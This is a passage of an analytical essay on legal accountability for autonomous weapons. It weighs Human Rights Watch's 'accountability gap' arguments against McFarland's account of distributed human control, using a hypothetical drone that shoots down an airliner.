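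Human Rights Watch has returned to the subject several times. Its *Making the Case* (2016) answers 16 arguments against a ban, and a 2025 report deals with human rights law. The 2015 report does not name McFarland, but the others may.

### An airliner that nobody meant to attack

Suppose a state sends an armed drone to patrol a coast and shoot down enemy bombers, with nobody supervising it. Its software classifies an airliner as a bomber, the drone fires, and everyone on board the airliner dies. Neither the commander who launched the drone nor the engineers who wrote the software wanted this.

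Human Rights Watch first argues that the weapon itself cannot be held criminally responsible. A crime requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, and a machine has no state of mind. International courts generally try only human beings, and punishing a drone would achieve nothing. McFarland would presumably accept all of this, since he thinks machines are not subjects of IHL.

A commander is directly responsible for a crime only if they commit, plan or order it, and this commander ordered a patrol, not an attack on an airliner. In Human Rights Watch's view, the commander is at most responsible for "deploying the robot". To convict, a court would have to find that launching it in those circumstances amounted to an intention to attack indiscriminately. Proof would also be difficult because the programmer and the operator both give the weapon something like orders, and each could blame the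 other. If control is spread among more people, as McFarland argues, this problem gets worse.

Under a separate doctrine, command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. This looks more promising because the commander need not have wanted the crime, but Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles. The drone had no guilty mind, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The commander did not know what was coming and received no information alarming enough to require an inquiry. Nobody can punish a drone, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it. A commander who has lost contact with the drone may also lack "effective control", the practical ability to prevent a crime.

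After the first airliner incident, the commander would know about the danger. Human Rights Watch asks whether that knowledge would count only for the one drone or for every drone of the same model, and leaves the question open. It should count for all of them if they run the same software, because the next drone is likely to make the same mistake. This partly answers Human Rights Watch's concern that a weapon could commit repeated violations before anyone had a duty to stop it. The answer is weaker for weapons that keep learning, since two drones that were identical when they left the factory may behave differently a month later.

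The passengers' families might sue instead. Human Rights Watch focuses on the United States, where plaintiffs have an unusually good chance of winning, and finds that even there the families would probably lose. The US government is immune from claims about policy choices, combat activities and events in foreign countries, and military contractors have much of the same immunity. In the report's best example, which is close to the imaginary case, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, and US courts rejected claims by the passengers' heirs against the government. The manufacturer of the air-defence weapon was also immune.

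However, the crew of the *Vincennes*, not a machine, decided to fire. The gap in civil law is real, but it is older than AWS, and banning AWS would not close it.

Families who somehow overcame immunity would still have to prove that the drone was defective. Software that worked as designed has no manufacturing defect. A claim of bad design would need expensive expert witnesses and probably a safer weapon for comparison. A no-fault scheme, like the American one for vaccine injuries, would pay the families without such proof. Human Rights Watch objects that these payments assign no blame, so they neither deter future violations nor give victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party punished.

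### Can a prosecutor reach the developers?

If control has moved to the developers, a prosecutor might charge them. They did not fire at the airliner, so the natural charge is aiding and abetting. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers people who provide the means for a crime, but only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Engineers who wanted to shoot down bombers had no such purpose. Somebody must also have committed the crime they supposedly aided. If the commander had no guilty mind, nobody did, and the charge fails for much the same reason as command responsibility.

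Timing is another obstacle. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and the engineers may have finished their work years before the war began. Peretko cites McFarland and McCormack for this point, and adds that the people who bought the weapon may escape liability for the same reason. The problem is serious for a weapon that a state buys and stores, but probably less so for one whose developers change its software during a war. Those developers act during the conflict and may know quite well how soldiers are using the weapon.

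McFarland and McCormack concluded that existing statutes and cases could make it difficult to hold developers liable. This is a considerable concession from McFarland, who argues that responsibility moves with control, and it puts him close to Human Rights Watch on developers. The two also agree about states. Human Rights Watch says it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used the drone responsible, but that this would not punish any individual. In *Accountability*, a chapter of his book, McFarland (2020) finds that autonomy would not greatly affect the law of state responsibility, but that this law is unlikely to restrain violations sufficiently.

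The 2014 article has even been used to support the opposing view. An article from Rethinking SLIC argues that the liability gap widens as the nearest human gets further from the weapon, and quotes McFarland and McCormack's observation that an AWS may displace "combat personnel from the roles they have traditionally occupied". McFarland's idea that control is redistributed can therefore explain why a gap might open, because control moves to people whom the criminal law cannot easily reach.

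After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. A single peacetime case is weak evidence, but it also suggests that blame may stay with the person nearest to the harm even when other people designed the system.

### Soldier or weapon

When Human Rights Watch discusses command responsibility, it describes fully autonomous weapons as "analogous to subordinate soldiers" because they make their own determinations about targets. McFarland rejects this comparison and sees them as weapons with capable control systems. The dispute over accountability does not depend entirely on this disagreement. Human Rights Watch also considers direct responsibility on the assumption that the drone is an ordinary weapon, and still finds it hard to hold the operator responsible, because the operator probably did not foresee civilian casualties.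 Rejecting the comparison also rules out command responsibility, since a drone that is only a weapon is not a subordinate, and it does not provide another basis for a conviction.

Showing that the decision to launch the drone is a decision to attack would help McFarland more. He says roughly this in his post for the ICRC, where he treats switching on a weapon that may then attack by itself as a human decision to attack. The post does not mention Human Rights Watch, but it contradicts the claim that the commander only decided to deploy something. It is fairly convincing as an account of control, since setting a trap involves more than deciding where to put it.

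It is a much weaker basis for a conviction, because knowing that something may happen is not the same as intending it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge. This excludes recklessness, in which a person sees a risk and takes it anyway. Other courts may be less strict. Crootof's *War torts* (2016) says that prosecutors can prove some war crimes by showing that the accused acted recklessly.

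The drone commander's guilt would therefore depend on what the commander knew. If the patrol area lay across a busy air route and the commander knew that the drone could not tell airliners from bombers, a court could probably treat the launch as an intentional attack on civilians, even under the ICC's rules. If the commander knew only that an airliner might stray into the area, the ICC would probably acquit, but a court that accepts recklessness might convict. If the drone had passed every reasonable test and there was no air route nearby, nobody would be guilty in any court.

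The disagreement matters most when the commander knew of a risk and took it. States could close much of that part of the accountability gap by making recklessness enough for a conviction, whether or not they ban autonomous weapons.

McFarland replies to the accountability argument in his 2020 chapter. He works through the elements of a war crime within the ICC's jurisdiction and rejects the suggestion that autonomy would create an accountability gap that would "rob the law of its normative power". Rejecting a gap that serious is consistent with his 2014 doubts about prosecuting developers, because the law of war already survives many civilian deaths for which nobody goes to prison. This reading is an inference, but it is the easiest way to reconcile the two positions.

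Human Rights Watch has a better argument than that some deaths would go unpunished. Replacing pilots with drones could turn some crimes into accidents without saving the victims. A fighter pilot who recognises an airliner and shoots it down has committed a crime, but a drone that fires at the same airliner has malfunctioned or met a situation that nobody planned for. On the other hand, a drone will not shoot down an airliner out of hatred or revenge, so some of those crimes would not happen. Whether victims would be better off depends on how often the drones make mistakes, and we cannot learn that from the law of accountability.

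### Meaningful human control

The campaign's preferred standard, "meaningful human control", is older than either side's main work on accountability. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Richard Moyes, who heads the British disarmament group Article 36, coined the phrase in 2013 and applied it to "individual attacks". His requirements included adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for those who plan and carry out the attack. The Center complains that Article 36 left much of the standard vague, including how it relates to existing international law.

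In his 2022 article, McFarland also asks for enough information, and his commander also takes a positive action by launching the drone. The main difference is that Moyes wants a person to control each attack, whereas McFarland could accept control over a whole patrol, which might involve three attacks or none, provided that the responsible person could still meet their duties under IHL.

In its 2015 report, Human Rights Watch defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control, which makes the standard of control part of the definition. The definition includes a weapon with a human supervisor if the supervision is too limited to matter, but Human Rights Watch treats missile-defence systems such as the American Phalanx only as precursors. As a result, the two sides are often discussing different weapons. If a commander had enough information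 and ability to intervene to pass McFarland's test, Human Rights Watch might well say that the weapon was not fully autonomous.

McFarland has also answered the campaign's standard directly. Oxford University Press lists a chapter by McFarland and Jai Galliott, "Understanding AI & Autonomy: Problematizing the Meaningful Human Control Argument Against Killer Robots", in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2021 collection that Galliott edited with Duncan MacIntosh and Jens David Ohlin. Because its title explicitly targets the campaign's argument, the chapter is better evidence of direct engagement with that argument than anything in his general account of autonomy.

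He had already given a version of his answer in the comments below the ICRC post, writing that whether control is meaningful must depend on "the combined effect of all forms of control applied to the weapon", including live commands and the instructions in its software. One commenter doubted that a programmer's decision about how to build software corresponds to the weapon later classifying a particular object as a military target.

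This is a good objection. The drone's engineers decided which sensor readings would count as a bomber, but none of them decided that this aircraft was a bomber. McFarland can answer that the commander had to judge whether the software was good enough for that stretch of coast. The commander's judgement then matters most, and it is limited by how well the commander understands the software.

In March 2025 the chair of the CCW's expert group raised a similar question, asking participants whether direct control was necessary. In a May statement, Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed the chair's paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and repeated its call for meaningful human control. The chair's phrase is closer to McFarland's view than the campaign's older phrase is, because it allows the necessary control to vary with the circumstances. The resemblance is not evidence that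 anyone had read his work.

The campaign has also broadened its case beyond war. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) considers policing as well as armed conflict, and describes AWS as selecting targets from sensor processing "rather than human inputs". McFarland would probably object to that phrase, because people write the software and choose the target profile. The report's press release, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), also lists threats to privacy, peaceful assembly and the right to a remedy. McFarland's book is about the law of armed conflict, so it offers little on these threats, and a police force that used an autonomous weapon on a protest would need a different defence.

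### Would a gap justify a ban?

Even if there is an accountability gap, it does not follow that states should ban AWS. Crootof agrees with Human Rights Watch that these weapons will cause serious violations without any person acting intentionally or recklessly, but she thinks nobody should be criminally liable in such cases. She would instead make states answer for the harm through what she calls "war torts". This suits the airliner case, since the state sent the drone and can afford to pay. Human Rights Watch would still find it inadequate if no individual bore any blame.

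Other scholars compare AWS with the people they would replace. Heller (2023) argues that an accountability gap already exists when humans make the targeting decisions. A reply in the same journal, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), accepts this but denies that the gap is inevitable. It also denies that the gaps in human and AWS warfare can be cleanly compared, because autonomous weapons work within larger systems of people and machines. This second point is close to McFarland's view that it is misleading to treat the weapon as a separate decision-maker. But he uses the idea to argue that humans are still in control, while the reply uses it to argue that credit and blame are hard to assign.

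Some scholars would change the law so that more people could be held liable. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes adapting command responsibility and accessory liability, the two doctrines that fail in the airliner case. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a SIPRI report, examines states' obligations during development as well as use. McFarland and McCormack raised the question of developers' responsibility years earlier, but these scholars could have reached it independently.

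McFarland puts more weight on prevention. In his 2020 chapter, he treats legal review as a form of accountability that applies before anyone is hurt, but acknowledges that complex autonomous machines are technically difficult to review. A review that tested the drone against civilian air traffic might have saved the airliner.

Human Rights Watch doubts that states would respect the limits a review set. Before the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, defenders of those weapons often said that armies could lawfully use them against an isolated military target in a desert. Yet even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas. This is a strong argument against relying on careful use, and McFarland's legal analysis does not answer it. He concludes that states can use AWS lawfully in some circumstances, but the history of cluster munitions concerns whether armies keep to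 such limits once they own the weapon.
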